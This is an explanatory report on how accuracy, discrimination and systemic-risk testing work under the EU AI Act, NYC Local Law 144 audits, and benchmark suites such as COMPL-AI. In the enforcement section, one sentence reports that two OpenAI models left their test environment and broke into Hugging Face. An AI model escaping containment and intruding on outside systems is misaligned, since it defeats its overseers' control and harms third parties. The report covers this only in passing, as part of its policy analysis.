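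To make the test data representative, developers most often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in each part of the data. This becomes difficult with several characteristics. Two sexes, five age groups and six skin types make 60 combinations, so 200 melanomas would give an average of just over three per combination. Developers then usually preserve the proportions for each characteristic separately, and the results for a combination such as older women with dark skin can be badly wrong without anyone noticing. Whoever chooses the characteristics therefore decides whose results will be reliable, which also matters in tests for discrimination. Characteristics of the image, such as the camera that took it, can be relevant too.

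The hypothetical provider in AESIA's example collects complaints in equal proportion from every territory so that differences in population don't skew the data. This makes failures in small territories easier to find, but the overall score no longer measures how well the system performs on a typical complaint. The provider could report both the results for each territory and an average weighted by the real number of complaints.

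Test results for rare conditions can also mislead. To save effort, a provider might test its app on 200 people with melanoma and 200 without. The cautious program would again find 190 of the melanomas, if they were like those in the general population, but it would raise about one false alarm instead of 380. Its precision would be over 99% in this test, while among 100,000 ordinary users two in three of its alarms would be false. Changing the mix affects precision, accuracy and the F-score, but not recall. A provider that quotes any of the affected metrics should state how common the condition was in the test data and how common it is among the intended users.

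Even good test data give only an estimate of a system's performance. Bootstrapping is a common way to measure the uncertainty. A computer draws many new test sets at random from the original one, repeating some cases and omitting others, and records how much the score varies. This can't show how the model performs on kinds of patients missing from the original data. Bisconti and Galisai propose that standards require confidence intervals, or ranges of plausible values, for all metrics relevant to safety. They also want laboratories to report how much results vary between runs and between hardware configurations. That would matter for a CV program built on a language model, which may rank the same applicants differently from one day to the next.

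The Act requires the documentation to describe the test data's main characteristics. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues would also have it explain how the provider selected and stratified the data and how it estimated the uncertainty, because an assessor can't tell whether to trust the score without this information.

### How many cases a pass mark needs

Suppose the app's maker wants to claim with 95% confidence that recall is above 95%. If the true recall were exactly 95%, the chance of finding all n melanomas in a sample would be 0.95ⁿ. The sample must be large enough to keep this chance at or below 5%, so that a perfect result is unlikely to be luck. That takes at least 59 melanomas, since 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.9%. A test with 59 melanomas and no misses therefore supports the claim.

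Only one person in 500 has melanoma in this example, so the maker would have to examine about 29,500 people chosen at random to expect 59 cases. A sample of that size could easily contain fewer, so to be 95% sure of getting at least 59, the maker would need about 36,000 people. Doctors would have to establish the correct diagnosis for all of them.

A single missed case changes the result considerably. Finding 58 of 59 is a recall of 98.3%, which sounds comfortably above the pass mark, but it supports only the claim that true recall is above about 92%. The maker would have needed a larger sample from the start:

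| Missed cases | Melanomas needed to support recall above 95% | People sampled at random |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 29,500 |
| 1 | 93 | 46,500 |
| 2 | 124 | 62,000 |
| 3 | 153 | 76,500 |

The maker can't start with 59 cases and add 34 more if the program misses one. That would give a program with exactly 95% recall two chances to pass, raising its probability of passing from 4.9% to about 7.5%. This is a statistical reason to follow the rule in Article 9(8) that providers define their metrics and thresholds beforehand. The test plan should fix the sample size and the permitted number of misses as well as the pass mark.

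A cheaper approach is to collect 59 confirmed melanomas from hospital archives. The arithmetic is the same, but archived cases may be more advanced and easier to recognise than those an app would see, and they can't be used to measure false alarms. The maker could measure recall on archived cases and false alarms on a smaller random sample of ordinary users, provided it explains why the archived cases are similar enough to those the app would see.

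The CV program's illustrative pass mark of 95% is also for recall, here the share of qualified applicants the program forwards. Qualified applicants are much more common than melanomas, so the maker can find 59 of them in a few hundred applications. Supporting the same claim for each age group is harder, because the maker needs 59 qualified applicants in every group.

### Ways to justify the number

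A large sample can show that recall is above 95%, but not that 95% is enough. The most intuitive way to justify a pass mark is to compare it with **current human performance**. If doctors now find 90% of melanomas, patients have some reason to accept a program that finds 95%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that the accuracy required depends on the program's role. In their example, a hospital offers high-risk patients a yearly check by a dermatologist, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. A program that replaced the yearly check would have to outperform dermatologists. One that only supported the general practitioner could be less accurate and still do some good.

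Comparing a program with human performance leaves several questions open, such as whether to use the average doctor or the best one, and whether the program must outperform the doctor on recall, precision or both. Some new uses have no human equivalent. Human performance can also be a poor benchmark, as when recruiters share a prejudice. People can usually question a doctor's or recruiter's judgement more easily than a program's, which is one argument for holding the program to a higher standard.

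**The state of the art** is a useful basis for a pass mark because the Act refers to it and it rises as technology improves. The European Commission's standardisation request defines it as a developed stage of technical capability that is accepted as good practice and isn't necessarily the latest experimental research, so a provider doesn't have to match the newest published results. AESIA's guide of December 2025 recommends comparing a system with established models and with a trivial baseline, such as always predicting the most common answer. But lists of reference models age quickly. For language models, the guide names BERT and the first three generations of GPT, which a current system could beat without being good enough for any particular use. The best available technology may also be too dangerous for a given use, or far better than an easy task requires.

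**The expected cost of errors** connects the pass mark most directly to harm. With the method used above, a provider can estimate the total harm from the program's misses and false alarms and compare it with the harm under the present arrangement. An authority can then challenge each assumption separately. But the answer may depend on a guess. The preferred melanoma program changes when U passes 5, and reasonable people could choose 3 or 50. A total also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A missed cancer harms the patient, the health service pays for unnecessary appointments, and the company that chooses U bears neither loss directly.

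A **sector rule** would take the decision away from the company, which has an interest in the result. Bisconti and Galisai propose general standards that define the methods and sector profiles that add the numbers. A profile for clinical decision support could set a minimum recall for a stated range of disease frequency and a minimum share of healthy people the system must correctly clear. Competing products would have to meet the same minimums, chosen by people who know the field. But somebody has to write the profile first, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues find no general scientific consensus on acceptable error rates across fields. A fixed minimum can also become a target that companies have no reason to exceed.

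Providers can also **consult the people affected**. Patients know what a false alarm feels like, and job applicants may care more about a wrongful rejection than an employer does. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues call for deliberation that includes other disciplines and accepts disagreement. Consultation is particularly useful for questions without a technical answer, such as the value of U. However, participants may disagree, and a company that selects them can influence the outcome. Consultation usually won't produce a number by itself, and any agreement the participants reach doesn't bind a court.

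These methods work better together than alone. The provider should normally start from a sector rule if a suitable one exists. If not, human performance can serve as a minimum when the program replaces human work. Consultation can inform the weights for different errors, and the state of the art can show whether a better result was realistically possible. If the methods point to different numbers, the file should include the rejected numbers and the reasons for rejecting them.

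### What to expect from the accuracy standard and official benchmarks

The general standard on accuracy, formerly planned as part of prEN 18229-2, is now prEN 18229-4. Work on it formally began on 4 August 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from DIN, Germany's national standards body. DIN lists the same starting date for a separate standard on robustness. The accuracy project began just under sixteen months before the first high-risk duties apply, and the delay to the logging draft was almost that long. The Commission's request, as adopted in June 2025, expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission would have to extend or replace it if the work takes longer.

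The standard will probably leave the pass mark to providers. The Commission asked for specifications that require providers to select, declare and validate their own accuracy metrics and levels. It wants metrics for particular kinds of system only "where justified". StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the standard as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". Bisconti and Galisai point out that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect a standard that mainly governs procedure, because European standards bodies generally avoid difficult value judgements.

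Leaving the pass mark to the provider is defensible, because a committee that doesn't know a product's purpose can't judge how serious its errors are. But a provider could follow every procedure in the future standard and still choose a pass mark that an authority considers too low. The presumption of conformity would then be of limited help, because the standard would not specify what the pass mark should be.

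Official benchmarks could have reduced the uncertainty, but Article 15(2), as the European Commission reproduces it, only requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," their development, working with bodies such as metrology (measurement) authorities. The Commission doesn't have to produce any itself, and the provision sets no deadline. No official benchmark for the accuracy of high-risk systems appears to exist yet. MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies* reports that the Commission's research arm has published six studies with scientific methods and benchmarks, but these concern general-purpose models.

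A benchmark for melanoma apps could still help hospitals compare products. If every provider tested on the same hidden images and reported the same counts, none could improve its score by choosing easier patients. But Article 15(2) covers only the "technical aspects" of measurement, so even with a complete set of official benchmarks, each provider would have to justify its own pass mark.

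## Testing for discrimination, where law and statistics differ

A CV-screening program can meet its pass mark for accuracy and still discriminate. Statisticians have many ways to compare how a program treats two groups, but EU law doesn't say which comparison to use or how large a difference is unlawful. New York City specified a formula in the rules for its hiring-algorithm law, but it set no pass mark for the result and largely left employers to decide whether the law applied to them.

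### What EU law prohibits

Article 10(2) of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited under EU law. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. Annex IV requires providers to document the metrics they use to measure "potentially discriminatory impacts" but doesn't name any. The maker of the CV program has to consult the EU's older equality directives to find out what counts as discrimination. In employment, these cover sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation.

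Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of one of these characteristics. One example would be a program that deducted points for being over 50. Employers can justify direct discrimination only under narrow exceptions, although the rules on age are more flexible.

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. If the program deducts points for gaps in employment, it may disadvantage women who stopped work to raise children. A court would have to decide which applicants to compare, whether the disadvantage is serious enough, whether such gaps help predict performance in warehouse work, and whether a less harmful criterion would achieve the same aim.

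The directives set no numerical limit. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought these figures did not, on their face, show that a considerably smaller percentage of women qualified. But it added that a smaller gap could be evidence of discrimination if it persisted over a long period.

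An applicant who sues must first present facts that suggest discrimination, and these can include statistics. The employer then has to prove that it didn't discriminate. A test can therefore provide evidence for the first step or show a provider that a case is possible, but the employer's justification needs separate evidence and argument.

### Group metrics and why they conflict

Computer scientists usually compare groups on one of these measures:

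- **Equal selection rates:** the program forwards the same share of each group.
- **Equal error rates:** the program forwards the same share of the qualified applicants in each group, and the same share of the unqualified ones.
- **Calibration:** a score means the same thing in each group. If 70% of younger applicants with a certain score are qualified, so are 70% of older applicants with that score. For a yes-or-no result, the nearest equivalent is equal precision, the share of forwarded applicants who are qualified.

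These measures conflict when the groups have different base rates, meaning different shares of qualified people. Suppose 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people apply, and recruiters mark 500 of the younger and 250 of the older applicants as qualified. The first column of figures shows how the program treats younger applicants. The other columns show three ways it could treat older applicants, each matching the first column on a different measure.

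| | Younger | Older, equal error rates | Older, equal precision | Older, equal selection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants forwarded | 400 of 500 | 200 of 250 | 200 of 250 | 250 of 250 |
| Unqualified applicants forwarded | 100 of 500 | 150 of 750 | 50 of 750 | 250 of 750 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 35% | 25% | 50% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% | 80% | 50% |

A little algebra shows that better programming can't remove the conflict. Let p be the base rate, r the share of qualified applicants forwarded and f the share of unqualified applicants forwarded. Then:

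selection rate = f + p(r − f)

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

If r and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the selection rates can match only if r equals f, which would make the program no better than chance at telling qualified applicants from unqualified ones. Precision can match in a useful program only if f is zero, meaning the program never forwards an unqualified applicant. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan published proofs of conflicts like these in 2016.

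The choice of measure also depends on how much one trusts the recruiters' marks. Error rates and precision use them, so a program that copied the recruiters' prejudices could score perfectly on both, even if the true base rates were equal. Selection rates don't depend on the marks, but they can't distinguish a biased program from one that has correctly found fewer qualified people in one group.

### Whether software can decide what is fair

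*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) argues that automating non-discrimination may be impossible in Europe. EU law deliberately provides no fixed, uniform framework for testing for discrimination, because judges interpret equality in the context of each case. A developer who writes a comparison group and a threshold into code is therefore deciding questions that the law leaves to courts.

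They don't oppose measurement. They want a regular procedure that gives judges comparable statistics, and propose a measure called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the rejected applicants with its share of the successful ones, first overall and then among applicants who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the CV program handles two kinds of vacancy:

| Applicants forwarded | Younger | Older |
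|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Office jobs | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| All jobs | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

Overall, older people make up 58% of the rejected applicants but 38% of those forwarded. Within each kind of job, they make up the same share of both groups. That would reassure a court if people had freely chosen where to apply, but it would be misleading if the employer had steered older people towards the office jobs, where most applicants are rejected. The software can calculate both results, but someone has to decide which comparison is fair.

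Later work has looked for more common ground between law and statistics. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) compares the values behind fairness metrics with the reasoning of the Court of Justice, and finds that both often leave their assumptions unstated. If so, lawyers also have to explain what they mean by equality before engineers can be expected to measure it. *It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) tries to connect the two fields through the AI Act, whose rules for high-risk systems may refer both to traditional discrimination law and to machine learning's fairness concepts.

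*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (Ruohonen, 2024) uses hypothetical scenarios to show that companies can lawfully correct discriminatory bias, but could break the law in some situations. The method of correction matters. If the maker of the CV program added points for everyone over 50, younger applicants could complain of direct discrimination. Removing a criterion that disadvantages older people and doesn't predict performance would be much easier to defend.

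Wachter and colleagues make a strong case against letting software give the final verdict, but automatic measurement is still useful. The maker of the CV program could calculate selection rates every night and send large or persistent gaps to a lawyer. The AI Act makes such checks more necessary because the provider has to look for bias before any applicant has complained or a judge has chosen the right comparison.

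### The four-fifths rule

Many companies use a simpler American test. The four-fifths rule divides one group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 counts as a warning of adverse impact, the US term for a disproportionate effect on a group. The rule ignores the number of applicants, so it can give odd results:

| | Small employer | Large employer |
|---|---|---|
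| Applicants in each group | 200 | 10,000 |
| Selection rates | 30% and 22.5% | 30% and 27% |
| Ratio | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes |
| Difference divided by its standard error | 1.70 | 4.70 |
| Probability of a gap this large by chance | 8.8% | About 3 in a million |

The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error. The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, but its result isn't significant. The large employer passes, although chance is a very unlikely explanation for its result. If the large employer had selected both groups at 30%, another 300 people would have gone forward, compared with 15 at the small employer.

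Statistical significance cannot replace the rule because it depends heavily on sample size. With 100,000 applicants in each group, even rates of 30% and 29.5% would differ significantly. A provider should therefore report the size of the gap, its uncertainty and the number of people affected. It should also compare rejection rates. If a program forwards 98% of younger applicants and 90% of older ones, the ratio is 0.92, well above the rule's threshold, but the program rejects older applicants five times as often.

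US federal agencies adopted the rule in 1978 in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, smaller differences can also show adverse impact if they are statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers of people. An employer can still defend a test that has an adverse impact by showing that it relates to the job and meets a business need. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule has no special status in EU law.

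Software tends to apply the 0.8 ratio without these qualifications. In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues used it to define "disparate impact" in an influential computer science paper, and Aequitas, an open-source toolkit for bias audits, adopted 0.8 as its default threshold. A single ratio is easy to calculate and requires no information about who was qualified. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law, describes the rule as a convention that companies have strong incentives to meet because a lower ratio may attract scrutiny.

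### What New York's bias audit measures

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers may use an automated employment decision tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. They must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool. Most of the AI Act's duties apply to the company that makes a system, but under Local Law 144 the employer is responsible even if it rents the software.

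DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, sets out the calculation. The auditor calculates the selection rate for each category of sex, each category of race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two, then divides each rate by the highest rate among the categories to get the "impact ratio". The law doesn't require figures for age or disability, so an audit could miss the CV program's bias against older applicants.

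For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at the audit firm Holistic AI argue in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, but the top 20 applicants are all men. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, but an employer that interviews only the top 20 will interview no women.

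The rule sets no minimum impact ratio. In one of DCWP's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33. DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms that Local Law 144 requires no specific action after a poor result. Other discrimination laws still apply, but the city's Commission on Human Rights, not DCWP, handles complaints under the city's own discrimination laws.

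The treatment of small groups is another weakness. Auditors may leave out the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, provided they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. In DCWP's example of a tool that screens CVs, the only ratio below 0.8 is for Native American women, at 0.789. The tool selected 7 of 17, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90, so an auditor could reasonably call the figure unreliable. But if every auditor leaves out the ratios for such groups, it becomes harder to learn how these tools treat them.

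A member of the public also objected in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* that the audit treats any difference between groups as bias, whether or not the scores are valid. A typing test for typists and an irrelevant personality quiz could have the same impact ratio. US and EU discrimination law would treat them differently, because an employer could justify the typing test much more easily.

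### Who decides whether the law applies

The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the 2023 rule, this means the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives the CV program's score 40% of the weight and an interview 60%, the law doesn't apply. If the employer splits the interview into two criteria worth 30% each, the law does apply because the program's score now has the most weight, even though the tool and its influence are the same.

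Employers make this judgement themselves, so violations are very hard for outsiders to detect. For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice to applicants. Among the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, there were 14 audits and 12 notices.

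These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no such tool, or decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Others may have emailed their notices to applicants. The public therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, a situation termed "null compliance" in the study. Of 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The sample consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent the wider job market.

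Employers also had a reason to keep bad results private. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum penalty at $547,500 a year, based on a fine of $1,500 a day, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. Auditors said in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. In April 2025, a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disproportionate effects. The EEOC has been less of a threat since then, but applicants can still sue.

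### What the published audits contain

The audits in *Null Compliance* looked reassuring, with nearly all of their 386 impact ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, and a single low one puts it in the 53%, so the two findings conflict less than they appear to. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

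Gerchick and colleagues also found that 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated what would happen if all the missing people belonged to one group. If x people are missing, that group's selection rate lies between these limits:

lowest rate = known selected / (known applicants + x)

highest rate = (known selected + x) / (known applicants + x)

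In DCWP's example, a CV-screening tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.84, and 250 people had an unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Under the same extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could fall below 0.8, compared with 28% if the people with missing data resembled the known applicants. Even 28% is high enough to make a reported ratio of 0.8 or above doubtful.

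Other audits provided little information about real hiring. If an employer has too little data from actual use, the auditor may use test data, for which DCWP set no requirements. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results were unrelated to the tool. Employers may also rely on data pooled from several companies, even if those companies hire for different jobs or use different cut-offs.

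Auditors also interpreted the formula differently, disagreeing about which groups to consider when choosing the highest rate. An impact ratio can't exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of the audits included at least one ratio above 1. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules also don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, or how to interpret the evidence. Writing a metric into law makes results easier to compare only if the rules also specify the data, the comparison groups and what is being tested.

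### Enforcement since the Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

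DCWP relied on complaints to find violations, which was a poor strategy because applicants can rarely see violations of this law. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP, so some applicants' complaints may not have reached it either. The agency agreed to most of the recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

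DCWP has become more active since Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official, became commissioner in January 2026. But the early cases described in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) concern matters such as delivery workers' pay and illegal employment agency fees, not hiring algorithms. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, an October 2026 article in The Chief, a New York labour newspaper.

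The law firm WilmerHale's November alert, *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), reports that DCWP has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division. It advises companies to list the automated tools they use in employment decisions. The agency is now better equipped to check employers' claims that Local Law 144 doesn't apply to them, but no penalty under the law appears to have become public by early December 2026.

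## Building test suites for general-purpose models from the law

The maker of a CV-screening program can test it for that one use. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so its developer has to choose which of its many possible uses and misuses to test. Several research groups have built test suites that score such models against the AI Act. Most of these scores look like marks out of 100, but the same model can get 38 in one suite and 76 in another.

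### The duty to evaluate and the Code of Practice

The Act uses the amount of computation in training as a proxy for danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and so falls under Article 55, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55(1)(a) requires the developer to evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools" that reflect the state of the art, including through adversarial testing (red teaming). It does not specify a protocol, metric or pass mark.

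The Code of Practice supplies some of the detail. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts prepared it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to show compliance. Only its safety and security chapter deals with Article 55. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) describe the process this chapter requires as a cycle in which a developer identifies systemic risks, assesses and reduces them, monitors the model after release and reports serious incidents.

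The chapter names four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It also lists the capabilities, propensities and affordances that can give rise to them. Capabilities are things a model can do, such as finding security flaws. Propensities are things it tends to do, such as making up facts. Affordances come from the setting, such as access to a company's email. Developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable and must justify that decision, so the Code doesn't provide a common pass mark either.

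Much of the chapter resembles what large developers had already promised. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the safety measures in the third draft with public documents from more than a dozen companies. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the measures are feasible, though companies may not follow their own policies.

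### Signatories and enforcement

About 26 companies initially signed the Code, and Meta said it wouldn't, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). In September 2026 the Commission's page listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba weren't on the list. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must find another way to show that it meets them.

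The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, lists the Office's main powers: demanding documents and information, evaluating a model and requiring access to it, ordering corrective measures, and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

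The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A unit of that size has to rely heavily on developers' own tests. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. No fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026.

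An incident in July had already raised doubts about how much the Office learns from developers. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post.

### What public benchmarks cover

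Developers publish scores on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Prandi and colleagues examined whether such scores could supply the evidence the Code calls for. They collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks. The largest was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labelled each question with any of the Code's 13 capabilities and 9 propensities that the question tested.

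On a sample of 597 questions that experts had also labelled, the model's agreement with the experts beyond chance (kappa) was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The Code doesn't specify which capabilities and propensities contribute to which systemic risk, so the team made that connection itself.

| Systemic risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
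|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN knowledge |
| Cyberattacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading human oversight |

Manipulation seems well covered only because the count includes factual errors and social bias. A wrong answer to an MMLU history question counts as a hallucination, and hallucinations count towards manipulation. Of the 844 questions on loss of control, 813 are labelled "misalignment", and most of these are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. Five of the 22 capabilities and propensities have no questions, including self-replication, automated AI research and collusion with other AI systems.

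Some of the labels look wrong. More than half of the CBRN count comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Gemini labelled 1,852 of the exam's 2,500 questions as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully. The totals are also inflated, because the 115,700 MMLU questions include nearly 100,000 training questions that developers don't use for scoring.

The choice of benchmarks affects the result even more. Prandi and colleagues' own survey of five developers showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the study's six benchmarks don't include those tests. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The study is good evidence that general knowledge and bias scores can't show compliance with the Code, but weak evidence that nobody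 tests models for dangerous skills.

### How COMPL-AI turned the Act into scores

In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started from the law and looked for benchmarks to match. They worked at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI, a company that also sells AI evaluations. The Code didn't exist yet, so they worked directly from the Act. Because a company may build a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, they combined the duties for both classes and marked which apply to each.

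They sorted the duties under six ethical principles in Recital 27, turned them into technical requirements and chose benchmarks for each requirement. Every benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The team averaged the benchmark scores for each requirement, then the requirements under each principle, and finally the principles. It tested 12 models, and GPT-4 Turbo came first:

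| Principle | Scores for technical requirements | Score for principle |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness 0.90, resistance to attacks 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Privacy and data governance | Copyright 1.00, privacy 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | Capabilities 0.89, interpretability 0.98, disclosure of AI 0.97, traceability 0.00 | 0.71 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias 0.86, absence of discrimination 0.50 | 0.68 |
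| Societal and environmental well-being | Harmful content 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Overall | | 0.84 |

The disclosure score comes from Article 50(1), which requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with an AI. The researchers turned this into a requirement that a model must deny being human. ChatGPT wrote 74 yes-or-no test questions, some direct ("Are you human being?") and some misleading ("Can you verify your human status?"). GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.97 means it answered 72 correctly. Claude 3 Opus answered all 74 correctly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.59 and the open model Yi-34B scored 0.36.

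Article 50(1) requires the provider to inform people, but the test measures only how a model answers when somebody asks. A telephone service could use a model with a perfect score and still break the law if it never told callers they were talking to an AI. A website could use Yi-34B and comply by displaying a clear notice above the chat window. The test is still worth running, since a model that claims to be human could contradict the notice.

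The interpretability score matches the law less closely. It stands in for the duties in Articles 13 and 14 to let deployers and overseers interpret a system's output. Guldimann and colleagues found no interpretability method that worked well enough on large language models, so they instead measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its success rate.

In one test, a model answers trivia questions and then assesses whether each answer was correct. In the other, it guesses film titles from emojis, and the researchers look at the probability it assigns to each option. Both tests use the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers:

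calibration error = sum over all groups of (answers in the group / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers, of which 45 (75%) are correct, and 60% confident in the other 40, of which 24 (60%) are correct. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09, which gives a score of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect calibration.

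Calibration helps users decide how far to trust an answer, but it doesn't explain the answer. A recruiter interpreting a CV program's ranking also needs to know why it put one applicant below another. Article 14(4)(c) concerns people's ability to interpret the output, and neither test involves a person. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration misses parts of the requirement, but a reader who sees only GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.98 for "Interpretability" wouldn't know that.

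### Duties that COMPL-AI could not measure

Some duties have no meaningful score in the results, for various reasons:

- **Human oversight** depends on the whole system and the people around it, so the team derived no technical requirement for a model on its own.
- **Explainability** had no adequate tools. Language models can write explanations of their answers, but these are often unreliable.
- **Corrigibility** had no clear technical definition. It also isn't a duty for providers. Article 7 mentions how easily people can correct or reverse an *outcome*, such as a wrongful rejection, as one factor in deciding which uses belong on the high-risk list.
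- **Training data** was unavailable for all 12 models, so the team couldn't check it for toxic or biased text.
- **Traceability** comes from Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks in AI-generated content. Every model scored 0 because none had a watermark that the team could test.

The privacy test produced very little information. The researchers gave each model a person's name and asked it to complete a sentence with that person's email address. They took the names from the Pile, a public collection of text, because they didn't know what most of the models were trained on. All 12 models scored 1.00, but a model with that score could still have memorised other people's data or revealed the addresses in response to a different question. The copyright test, which checked for passages from a sample of books, had much the same problem, with scores from 0.98 to 1.00.

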